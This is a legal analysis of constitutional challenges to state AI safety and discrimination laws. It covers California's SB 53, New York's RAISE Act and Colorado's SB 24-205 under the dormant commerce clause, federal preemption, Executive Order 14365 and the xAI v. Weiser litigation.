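The large developers that face fines under California's SB 53 have little reason to sue. The fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, and many of them had published frameworks before the law required it. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a model and report incidents, but it faces no fine under the act itself, so it would have trouble showing a credible threat of enforcement. The industry's usual allies are also divided. AEI, a think tank that generally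 favours free markets and has published defences of AI speech, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Developers may also prefer to wait for the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that he expects California to win, but warned that repeated requests for injunctions could lead to disclosure laws being blocked and reinstated unpredictably while models become more capable. *Sanchez* may also be changed or overturned. The panel was divided, and WilmerHale expected the losing parties to seek a rehearing before more of the court's judges or ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

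## State laws that reach beyond the state: the dormant commerce clause

A developer could also challenge a state AI law by arguing that one state may not regulate a national industry. This argument rests on the dormant commerce clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over interstate commerce. The limit applies even where Congress has passed no law on the subject, but Congress can authorise state laws that courts would otherwise strike down.

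A court first checks whether the law discriminates against other states. The Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that closed the state's landfills to other states' waste, and a Hawaii tax break for certain liquors made from local plants. A discriminatory law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and no reasonable even-handed alternative exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

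If the law treats everyone alike, the court considers whether it directly controls business in other states. Finally, the court applies the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), upholding an even-handed law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. The company already packed them just across the border in California and would have needed a new $200,000 plant to comply. The Court thought Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons was too slight to justify that expense.

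SB 53 and the RAISE Act should pass the discrimination test. SB 53 covers large developers wherever they are based, and several are headquartered in California, so the state has mostly burdened its own industry. New York's RAISE Act falls mainly on out-of-state companies, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running petrol stations, even though every affected producer was from out of state.

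Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, suggest that costly AI rules could protect large in-state companies from out-of-state challengers. They wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such challengers. Both laws now exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from most duties, which largely addresses this concern.

### *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

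The Supreme Court's most important recent decision on the other two questions concerns California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018. The law bans the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to lie down or turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups estimated that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2%. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but they asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states, and they argued that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test.

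The producers lost five to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), but the justices divided differently on each point, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary.

| Point | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No "almost per se" rule bars state laws with effects elsewhere | All nine | None |
| Judges cannot weigh this law's moral and health benefits against its economic costs | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson |
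| The producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| The case should end | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

The producers lost even though five justices found a substantial burden and six retained *Pike* balancing. Justice Barrett agreed that the burden was substantial but thought no court could weigh it against a moral benefit. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan were willing to balance, but only after a challenger had shown a substantial burden, which Sotomayor called "a threshold requirement" (quoted in Courthouse News).

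People on the industry's side have miscounted these votes. Only four justices joined the finding that the burden was insufficient. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority did, and Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum written for an industry group called the American Innovators Network, also presents the finding as the Court's. The four dissenters would have sent the case back so that the lower courts could apply *Pike*, but Perault and Ramaswamy write that they would have invalidated Proposition 12.

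Trial judges must therefore decide which opinion to follow. When no majority shares a reason, lower courts follow the narrowest reasoning among the justices who voted for the result. Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, conclude that the four-justice opinion on burden controls. On that view, a company cannot challenge a state law merely because it makes the company's preferred way of doing business more expensive. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion published by Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina points out that a judge who followed that opinion would be adopting a view that five justices rejected. The Congressional Research Service goes further and expects that challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That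 seems too strict, because six justices left room for *Pike* challenges to even-handed laws.

In *Ross*, the Court rejected the argument that a law is invalid simply because it changes what companies do elsewhere. It reinterpreted its older cases as being about protectionism. In one of them, New York had required distillers to promise that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices anywhere else, which deprived out-of-state firms of a competitive advantage. Laws that tie local prices to prices in other states remain invalid.

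The Court also left open whether a state may directly regulate a transaction that takes place entirely outside its borders. The limit on such laws may come from due process or from what Justice Neil Gorsuch called the "horizontal separation of powers", meaning that each state is sovereign only in its own territory. William Jay, another lawyer on the Andreessen Horowitz panel, imagined Idaho fining anyone who travels from Virginia to England, drinks a pint and eats stinky cheese. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so the fine would violate due process even if the Court abandoned the dormant commerce clause.

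### Drug prices and other appeals

The Eighth Circuit applied what was left of the doctrine in June 2025. Minnesota had prohibited manufacturers from excessively raising the prices of generic drugs that eventually reached consumers in the state. Manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers and don't control where the drugs go next. The state conceded that it could penalise a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs ended up in Minnesota. Judge Kobes (2025), in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, held that the law probably violated the dormant commerce clause because it controlled the price of sales outside the state, and that the challengers did not have to show discrimination.

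Minnesota asked the court to reconsider, arguing in its *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025) that the ruling contradicted *Ross* and decisions of the Third and Ninth Circuits. The Ninth Circuit decision, *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), matters most for California's AI laws. It upheld rules that restrict owners of the state's card rooms from investing in casinos elsewhere, so California could attach conditions to an in-state business that affected its owners' investments in other states. The petition did not save Minnesota's law. The federal district court in Minnesota closed the case that November with an *Order and Final Judgment* (2025) that the parties had agreed to.

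Other courts have split over nearly identical laws. The Fourth Circuit struck down Maryland's version in 2018, before *Ross*, while a federal trial judge in Illinois refused to block that state's version in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*. The drug makers appealed to the Seventh Circuit, where the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports them. Courthouse News reports that in the Eighth Circuit, Novartis has tried to extend the Minnesota ruling to a Missouri law on discounted drugs, arguing that Missouri also erred by regulating manufacturers.

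No AI safety law sets prices, so a court could limit the Minnesota ruling to pricing laws. Arnold & Porter says it is uncertain whether the ruling applies outside pricing. But AI companies also sell through intermediaries. A developer in Texas, for example, may license a model to a firm in Ohio whose app New Yorkers use. If a state regulates the first sale because of where the product ends up, the developer can make much the same argument as the Colorado manufacturer.

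### Rules on training and rules on models offered to residents

The California law in *Ross* banned selling pork in the state if the pigs had been raised inhumanely. Mezzina imagines a law that instead bans raising pigs inhumanely anywhere if the pork later reaches California. An Iowa farmer's costs might be the same under either law, but the second would regulate what the farmer does in Iowa. He thinks such a law would still raise serious constitutional questions.

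The same distinction separates two kinds of AI law. A rule that a company may not offer Californians a chatbot without publishing a safety framework regulates a transaction in California, and a court would treat it like the pork rule even if engineers did all the work elsewhere. A rule that a company may not begin training without a safety plan regulates the training, which might take place entirely in a Texas data centre. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 contained a rule of the second kind, which required developers to hold off training while an unreasonable risk remained. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court decided whether California could impose that requirement on a company in another state.

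A state would argue that dangerous training can hurt its residents even if the company never sells them anything, for example if a thief steals the weights and uses them to attack a local hospital. *Ross* gives this argument some support, because the Court was most doubtful about regulating out-of-state conduct that neither causes harm within the state nor is intended to. Arnold & Porter accept that significant in-state effects may be enough, but they doubt that a few local employees or customers would be enough. Their example is a North Dakota law on AI development everywhere, justified only by a general interest in "safe" AI.

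A state may be unable to regulate what a company does elsewhere, even if the company has its headquarters in the state. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not make its residents pay artists a royalty on works they sold in other states. *Ross* has weakened that decision and *Flynt* supports the opposite view, so it is unsettled whether California can regulate the training its own companies do outside the state.

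Most of SB 53's duties apply to models that companies release, but its text does not limit them to releases in California. Jay objects to laws that make a developer file or publish documents before it may deploy a model anywhere. He concedes that the burden is small but calls such a duty the "camel's nose into the tent", because a company would need one state's permission to sell in the other forty-nine. A court can avoid the problem by reading the law to cover only models available to Californians. California courts already presume that a statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does. The state would lose little under this reading, because few developers would release a major model everywhere except California.

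The summaries of risks from internal use are harder to defend this way. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratories has no California customers, so the state would need to point to work done in California or harm that could reach Californians.

Colorado's repealed discrimination law went further. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's argument that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. On that reading, a Coloradan who applied for a flat while living in Nevada could have brought a Nevada landlord's software under Colorado law. xAI, a Nevada corporation, also complained that the law covered development and deployment wholly outside Colorado, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Mealey's notes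 that xAI relied on the horizontal separation of powers as well as the commerce clause. This gave it a second argument if the court read *Ross* broadly. The Justice Department's complaint did not raise the law's effects on interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block. No court has ruled on the claim.

### What would count as a burden

Even if SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only in-state releases, a developer could challenge them under *Pike*. Its most obvious complaint would be the cost of compliance. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that protocols, audits and disclosures are easy for a company with a thousand lawyers but onerous for a start-up with none. They wrote about the RAISE Act in September 2025, before New York added the revenue threshold, and they do not estimate what it or SB 53 would cost. They cite a study finding that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12%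 and large companies' by less than 5%. But that law applies to small businesses throughout the economy, whereas most of the duties in SB 53 fall on a handful of very large developers.

If SB 53 cost each of five large developers $10 million a year, that would be at most 2% of revenue for any of them, and far less for the biggest. The pork producers alleged a 9.2% rise in production costs and a total bill of $290 million to $348 million. Five justices thought this was enough to begin balancing the burden against the law's benefits, but four did not. A developer with a much smaller bill would therefore need to show some other kind of burden.

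A developer could point to the difficulty of building a different model for each state. Arnold & Porter expect *Pike* claims to do best where a company cannot leave the state's market, cannot keep compliant and non-compliant products apart, or cannot pass its costs on to customers. They also mention laws whose costs fall mainly on consumers in other states. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but a developer that spends a billion dollars training one model cannot divide its product that way.

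A company can comply with a state disclosure law by publishing one framework for the whole country, without changing its model. Perault and Ramaswamy correctly object, though, that it could not comply by publishing only the risks its model poses in New York. Their objection applies much better to a rule about the model itself, such as the RAISE Act's original ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

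A company that runs its model on its own servers can usually withhold it from one state or change how it behaves there. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that websites routinely identify where their users are and vary advertising, prices and content accordingly. Courts once assumed that websites could not do this. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge struck down a New York law on online pornography partly because a publisher had no way to keep its pages out of New York. Goldsmith and Volokh argue that this assumption no longer holds and that internet firms should bear the cost of complying with local laws, as other firms do.

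Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the president's order against state AI laws, applies the same reasoning to AI. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and observed how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it offers only indirect support. The companies' conduct, such as xAI's decision to disable nudification for Minnesota users only, is better evidence.

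Developers that publish their weights cannot leave the New York market by choosing not to sell there, because they lose control of the files. Perault and Ramaswamy add that such developers often cannot raise prices either, because they give the model away. A judge might reply that open release is a "method of operation", which the four-justice opinion does not protect. Chief Justice Roberts's dissent in *Ross* gives these developers more support, since he objected that California's rule would force compliance on farmers who did not want to sell there. A state could meet much of this objection by excusing developers that make reasonable efforts to keep a model out of the state. Goldsmith and Volokh assume such an excuse in their defence of state internet laws.

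### Local benefits and evidence

Under *Pike*, a court weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its *local* benefits. This test is awkward for laws against catastrophe because much of their benefit goes to people in other states. An engineered pandemic, for example, would kill people in every state, and New Yorkers are about 6% of the US population.

Suppose a state law reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is $100 million a year nationwide, twice the $50 million that five developers would spend in the earlier example. But New York's share of the saving is about $6 million, and California's, with roughly 12% of the population, is about $12 million. A judge who compared the whole cost with New York's share alone would find a burden more than eight times the benefit.

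Courts are unlikely to weigh burdens and benefits that way. *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits, so the state does not have to prove their exact size. Climate cases also suggest that a state may protect its own residents from a harm that everyone shares. In *American Fuel v. O'Keeffe* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's limits on carbon in motor fuel, although Oregon alone could hardly change the climate. When the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat* discussed *Ross*, no court had struck down a state clean-energy law on *Pike* grounds alone. A rule that ignored shared harms would also have the odd result that no state could act against the dangers that threaten the most people.

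Duplication is a more serious problem for the second state to legislate. Once California requires a safety framework, a matching requirement in New York costs developers little but may also add little safety. New York would do better to stress what its law adds, such as incident reports within 72 hours and an office with expert staff.

Perault and Ramaswamy dispute that these laws make anyone safer. They argue that neither the RAISE Act nor another bill they discuss contained a provision that strengthened protection against harmful AI, and that a malicious company could comply by completing the paperwork. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 text, which they quote as requiring "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk. The criticism fits the amended law better, because a developer can now write its own commitments. Even so, the state can punish a company for breaking those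 commitments, and publication lets outsiders notice when they are weak. Perault and Ramaswamy would have states regulate harmful uses instead. Such laws can deter a local fraudster, but they will do little to deter a foreign hacker or someone who expects to die in his own attack.

A court would want evidence on both sides, and a state can lose for lack of it, as Iowa did in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981). Iowa banned 65-foot double trailers, which neighbouring states allowed, and said that shorter trucks were safer. The trucking company produced statistics and expert testimony showing that the longer trucks were just as safe. The ban forced haulers to drive around Iowa or switch to smaller vehicles at the border, and the Supreme Court struck it down.

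A developer challenging SB 53 would need records of what it spent to comply with the law, beyond the cost of the framework it had already published voluntarily, and proof that the law had delayed a release or raised prices in other states. If it claimed that it could not keep a model out of California, its engineers would have to explain why. The state would need examples of risks that developers found or reduced because they had to assess and report them. Neither side has much of this evidence yet, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

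If the same nine justices heard the case, the developer would need the four who dissented in *Ross* and one more vote. Barrett might supply it, because judges can weigh compliance costs against deaths and damage more easily than against cruelty to pigs. Sotomayor or Kagan might supply it if the company had no practical way to leave the market. But the dissenters voted only to let the pork producers try to prove their case, so even five votes might get the developer only a trial.

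### Whether AI needs a single national rule

Many opponents of state AI laws object more to their accumulation than to any one statute. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, warned that Colorado's approach would create a "patchwork of 50 state AI laws".

State rules can differ without conflicting. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the rules did conflict, because Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones. A truck driving between the two states had to stop and change its equipment, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. A similar conflict would arise for AI if one state required models to refuse certain medical questions and another forbade them to refuse. A company could vary its chatbot's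 answers by location, but it could not publish a single set of weights that obeyed both laws.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices in *Ross* did not decide how to treat conflicting state requirements. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that inconsistency is a separate ground for striking down a law, since firms that operate nationally already comply with many differing state rules. They would count it as part of the burden under *Pike*. Courts have sometimes also asked what would happen if every state copied the law in question. A developer could comply with fifty versions of SB 53 by publishing much the same framework each time, but fifty versions of Illinois's audit duty could be far more expensive if each state required its own auditor and method.

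In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) tries to turn the complaint about a patchwork of state laws into a constitutional rule. He argues that a state law is invalid if it closes off a national market, breaks up a subject that demands a uniform national rule, or hinders an established federal effort, even if no particular statute sets out that effort. He finds all three ideas in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis held that the state was suppressing competition rather than protecting its roads.

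Frazier thinks the RAISE Act fails the second test. He quotes its sponsor, Alex Bores, who said the bill would protect everyone in the "city, state, country, and world", and treats this as a sign that New York was making national policy. He compares the law to Arizona's limit on train length, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945). Railroads normally ran much longer trains, so they had to break them up before entering Arizona and reassemble them afterwards. He argues that if each state could set its own standard for frontier models, the strictest state would control the whole industry. He also thinks SB 1047 would have failed the first test, because it made access to California's market depend on shutdown switches, audits and risk assessments wherever a company developed its model.

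The comparison with *Southern Pacific* does not fit New York's current law. Frazier writes that no developer could train a model to satisfy New York, California and other states at once, but he describes the RAISE Act as requiring published protocols, incident reports and oversight by a state office. None of these requirements controls how a developer trains a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also do not shut anyone out of a market, whereas Washington did when it refused the bus permit. Frazier's argument is stronger against SB 1047, which would have required changes to the product.

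*Ross* is also a larger obstacle than Frazier allows. He argues that it left the older cases on market access and uniformity intact. But most of his examples concern roads and railways, and the Court distinguished such cases in a footnote, noting that "Pigs are not trucks or trains" (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, edited by Barnett and Blackman, 2023). Frazier replies that the internet and the power grid are the railways of the digital economy. Goldsmith and Volokh would distinguish the network from what travels over it, and on their view a chatbot is more like freight than track. Frazier acknowledges that each of his three tests rests on only a handful of cases and needs far more support.

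Three justices in *Ross* said that an industry that claims to need a uniform rule should ask Congress for one. AI companies have been doing so. A draft House bill of June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

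## Federal preemption and the challenge to Colorado's AI law

Congress could settle many disputes over state AI laws by passing a statute that displaces those laws. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause requires judges to apply valid federal law where state law conflicts with it. Congress had not passed such a statute by early December 2026. President Donald Trump has ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law.

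### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes a provision into a statute that overrides state law. The federal statute on medical devices, for example, bars states from adding certain "requirements." In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read that word to include the duties that courts enforce in negligence suits, so a man injured by a burst catheter lost his case against the manufacturer. A federal AI statute with the same wording might override laws like SB 53 and also bar many negligence suits against developers.

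Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate it. Federal law on AI is far too limited to support that inference. Even in nuclear safety, the standard example of field preemption, states keep some power. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state said it was concerned about the cost of waste disposal, not radiation. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages against a nuclear plant under state law.

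Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report serious incidents but kept the reports confidential so that companies would be frank. A state law requiring developers to publish the same reports would probably obstruct that purpose.

Preemption in any of these forms needs a valid federal statute or a rule that an agency made under one, so a president's policy alone is not enough. President George W. Bush directed state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum could not override Texas's rules of procedure. The Food and Drug Administration declared that its labelling rules preempted state lawsuits, but the Court refused to defer to that declaration in *Wyeth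 v. Levine* (2009). The Court has let some executive agreements with foreign governments override state law, but Trump's order on AI is not based on such an agreement.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls on Congress to help create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs agencies to act against the "most onerous" state laws until one exists. The order does not itself displace any state law. Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, reviewed the agencies' progress in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation.

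| Step | Deadline | Position on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sets up a litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| The Commerce Department lists onerous state laws | March 11 | No list |
| The Commerce Department sets conditions on broadband grants | March 11 | No notice |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a policy statement | March 11 | No statement, though in April the FTC promised one "very soon" |
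| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| White House advisers recommend legislation | None | Framework released in March |

In July the administration followed with a proposal targeting state AI laws it considered ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the administration singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

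The task force uses the Attorney General's ordinary power to bring lawsuits. According to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the task force's founding memorandum directs it to challenge state laws that are inconsistent with federal policy. A court, however, will strike down a law only if it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The order mentions preemption by "existing Federal regulations", but few federal regulations deal with AI models.

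The federal government also needs a legal basis for suing in its own name. It has one when a state interferes with a federal statute, as it argued against Arizona's immigration law in 2012. Its position is weaker when the injured party is a private company. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General could not sue over violations of individuals' Fourteenth Amendment rights unless Congress had authorised the suit. The government avoids this problem by supporting a company that has already sued, as the Justice Department did in Colorado. In August, the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, as Constantin reported.

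The Commerce Department's list rests on a statute that lets the department advise on communications policy. The list must include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could plausibly fall into the second group. But a state could keep enforcing a listed law, because the department's opinion that a law is unconstitutional is not binding. Not all of the president's allies want disclosure laws on such a list. The America First Policy Institute, for example, wants federal standards that distinguish transparency and child safety rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

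The FCC's step could in principle preempt state law, because a valid agency rule counts as federal law, but the agency's authority is limited. Congress gave it power over communication by wire and radio, and a company training a model in a data centre is not providing a communications service. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to block state net neutrality laws after the agency had given up its own authority to impose such rules on broadband. A national disclosure standard for AI models would probably fail for the same reason.

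The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the order's theory, a state that makes a company change a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers. This theory fits Colorado's law poorly, though it could work against a law that required a chatbot to state falsehoods. A bank that stops its lending model from using postcodes has not misled its customers, and a developer that adjusts its model can disclose the change. A policy statement also explains only how the agency reads the law. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the FTC has no authority over a state acting as a lawmaker.

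### Money as a substitute for preemption

The order also uses federal money to pressure states. It directs the Commerce Department to deny states with onerous AI laws part of their grants from a $42 billion broadband programme that Congress created in 2021. The department may withhold only "non-deployment funds", which are separate from the money for building networks. Other agencies must consider limiting their own grants to states that have no such law or that promise not to enforce it while they receive the money.

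Congress may attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The conditions must be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and they must not be coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found coercion where states that refused to expand the Medicaid health programme stood to lose funding worth more than a tenth of their budgets. Losing leftover broadband money would be a much smaller loss, so a state could not expect to win by arguing coercion.

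Colorado would do better to argue that Congress never imposed the condition on broadband funding. The broadband statute does not mention AI laws, and an agency cannot add a condition just because the president wants one. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised it. The link between AI laws and broadband is also weak. The AI order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state laws threaten efforts to build networks, but a safety framework for a frontier model has no obvious effect on laying fibre in rural Colorado. The order also limits the broadband condition to what federal law allows, which may be very little.

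### What Colorado required and what xAI challenged

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, health care, insurance, and legal or government services. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, give deployers documents on how they had tested for and reduced bias, publish a summary, and tell the Attorney General about discrimination that had occurred or was reasonably likely. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

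xAI sued on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contends that its chatbot Grok counts as high-risk because recruiters use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers use it to process documents. The company claims that every choice it makes in building Grok expresses its belief that AI should be "maximally truth-seeking". Reducing bias, it argues, would mean changing that message. Its example is a technique from the research literature in which a developer whose training data contains "he worked as an engineer" adds "she worked as an engineer" to balance it.

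Even if model design is speech, Colorado could reply that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, just as a law against hiring discrimination can forbid a "White Applicants Only" sign. xAI argues that the law depended on content because it applied when Grok wrote about a job applicant but not when it wrote about protein folding. That is true, but every law against hiring discrimination is limited to a particular subject in the same way.

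xAI is more persuasive about outputs that barely affect a decision. The law covered any content used as a basis for a decision, so it could have applied to a spreadsheet that lists applicants' names, law schools and grades for a judge hiring clerks. xAI also challenged the disclosure duties as compelled speech. That claim would go to the Tenth Circuit, which is free to disagree with the Ninth Circuit decisions that will shape the case over California's training-data law.

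xAI's commerce clause claim depends mostly on how far the law reached outside Colorado. The company has no office in the state and says that the burdens far outweigh any local benefit, which is the *Pike* test. But its complaint also says that it has many registered users and some business customers there. A court could therefore uphold the law for those sales and block it only for uses outside the state.

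### The equal protection theory

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026). It relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment and did not raise speech or commerce claims, probably because of how it entered the case. According to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judge admitted the United States under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important.

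Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that treat people differently by race and a form of intermediate scrutiny to laws that distinguish by sex. They apply only rational basis review to a neutral law that happens to affect one group more. The Justice Department therefore had to show that Colorado's law, which was meant to prevent discrimination, itself required or favoured discrimination. In a press release (Justice Department, 2026), it objected to both the duty to prevent unintended disparities and an exception for efforts to increase diversity.

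A lender's model might approve 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants even though it has no data on race. Lawyers call such a gap a disparate impact. The department argues that a lender who fears liability will adjust the model until the rates match, which means treating individual applicants according to their race. It says "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". It could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court decided *Ricci* under a civil rights statute, but Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate opinion that it would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact rules violate equal protection.

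Colorado has not filed an answer in court. Its best argument starts with the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a practice that produces a gap by showing that the job requires it, but may still lose if it refuses an equally good practice with a smaller gap. Colorado could argue that its law did not make a 20-point difference illegal by itself. The lender could also narrow the gap without looking at anyone's race. If postcodes explain most of the gap but do little to predict repayment, removing them makes the model fairer without making it less accurate.

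Colorado could add that the department's theory would endanger federal law. Congress has written disparate-impact liability into employment law, and in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law, while cautioning against racial quotas. xAI's complaint cites federal employment and housing laws as acceptable alternatives to Colorado's because they prohibit intentional discrimination. It does not mention that both also cover unintended effects. These points would probably persuade a trial judge, who must follow existing precedent, but the Supreme Court might be more willing to reconsider that precedent.

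The exception for diversity is harder to defend. It covered systems used to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. Colorado could argue that advertising a job more widely excludes nobody, and that an employer who rejected white applicants would still violate other laws. But the state had excused some race-conscious uses of AI while threatening to punish others, and a court might well call that a racial classification. Winning on this point might not help xAI much, because if the court removed only the exception, the company would still face the same duty of care and would have one less way to avoid it.

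### The pause, the repeal and the state of the case

On the day the Justice Department joined the case, it, xAI and Colorado jointly asked the court to pause enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later because a pause would save the parties the cost of litigating and harm nobody. He did not assess any constitutional claim. Jung's WLF commentary therefore overstates the outcome when it says that the court "fully blocked" the law and calls this the task force's first victory. It is also uncertain whether the task force was responsible, since Jenner & Block note that the department's announcement never mentioned it.

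Colorado also had its own reasons to agree. Its Attorney General, Phil Weiser, had called the law "really problematic" in August 2025, and he and Governor Jared Polis had repeatedly asked the legislature to revise or delay it. They had little reason to defend in court a statute they expected to change, so their agreement is weak evidence that they thought xAI would win.

The pause covers investigations as well as penalties. The text of the order protects every company, not only xAI, and that protection extends to the replacement law, SB 26-189. According to Mills, SB 26-189 is narrower than SB 24-205 and focuses on tools that use personal data to make predictions or recommendations that materially influence important decisions. It requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data behind it. The Attorney General published draft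 rules in August.

No court has ruled on the merits of any claim in *xAI v. Weiser*, and by mid-November 2026 xAI had not asked for an injunction. Federal courts do not normally rule on repealed laws, so xAI will probably have to redirect its claims at the new law. The compelled-speech claim could apply to the new law's documentation duties. The federal government will have much less to challenge if the new law lacks both the duty to prevent disparities and the exception for diversity.

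### Bills in Congress

In 2025 Republicans tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The House version would have lasted ten years. The Senate version had become a condition on new broadband funding by the time senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House returned to the idea in March 2026, when it used a policy framework to ask Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Dozens of AI bills have since accumulated in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

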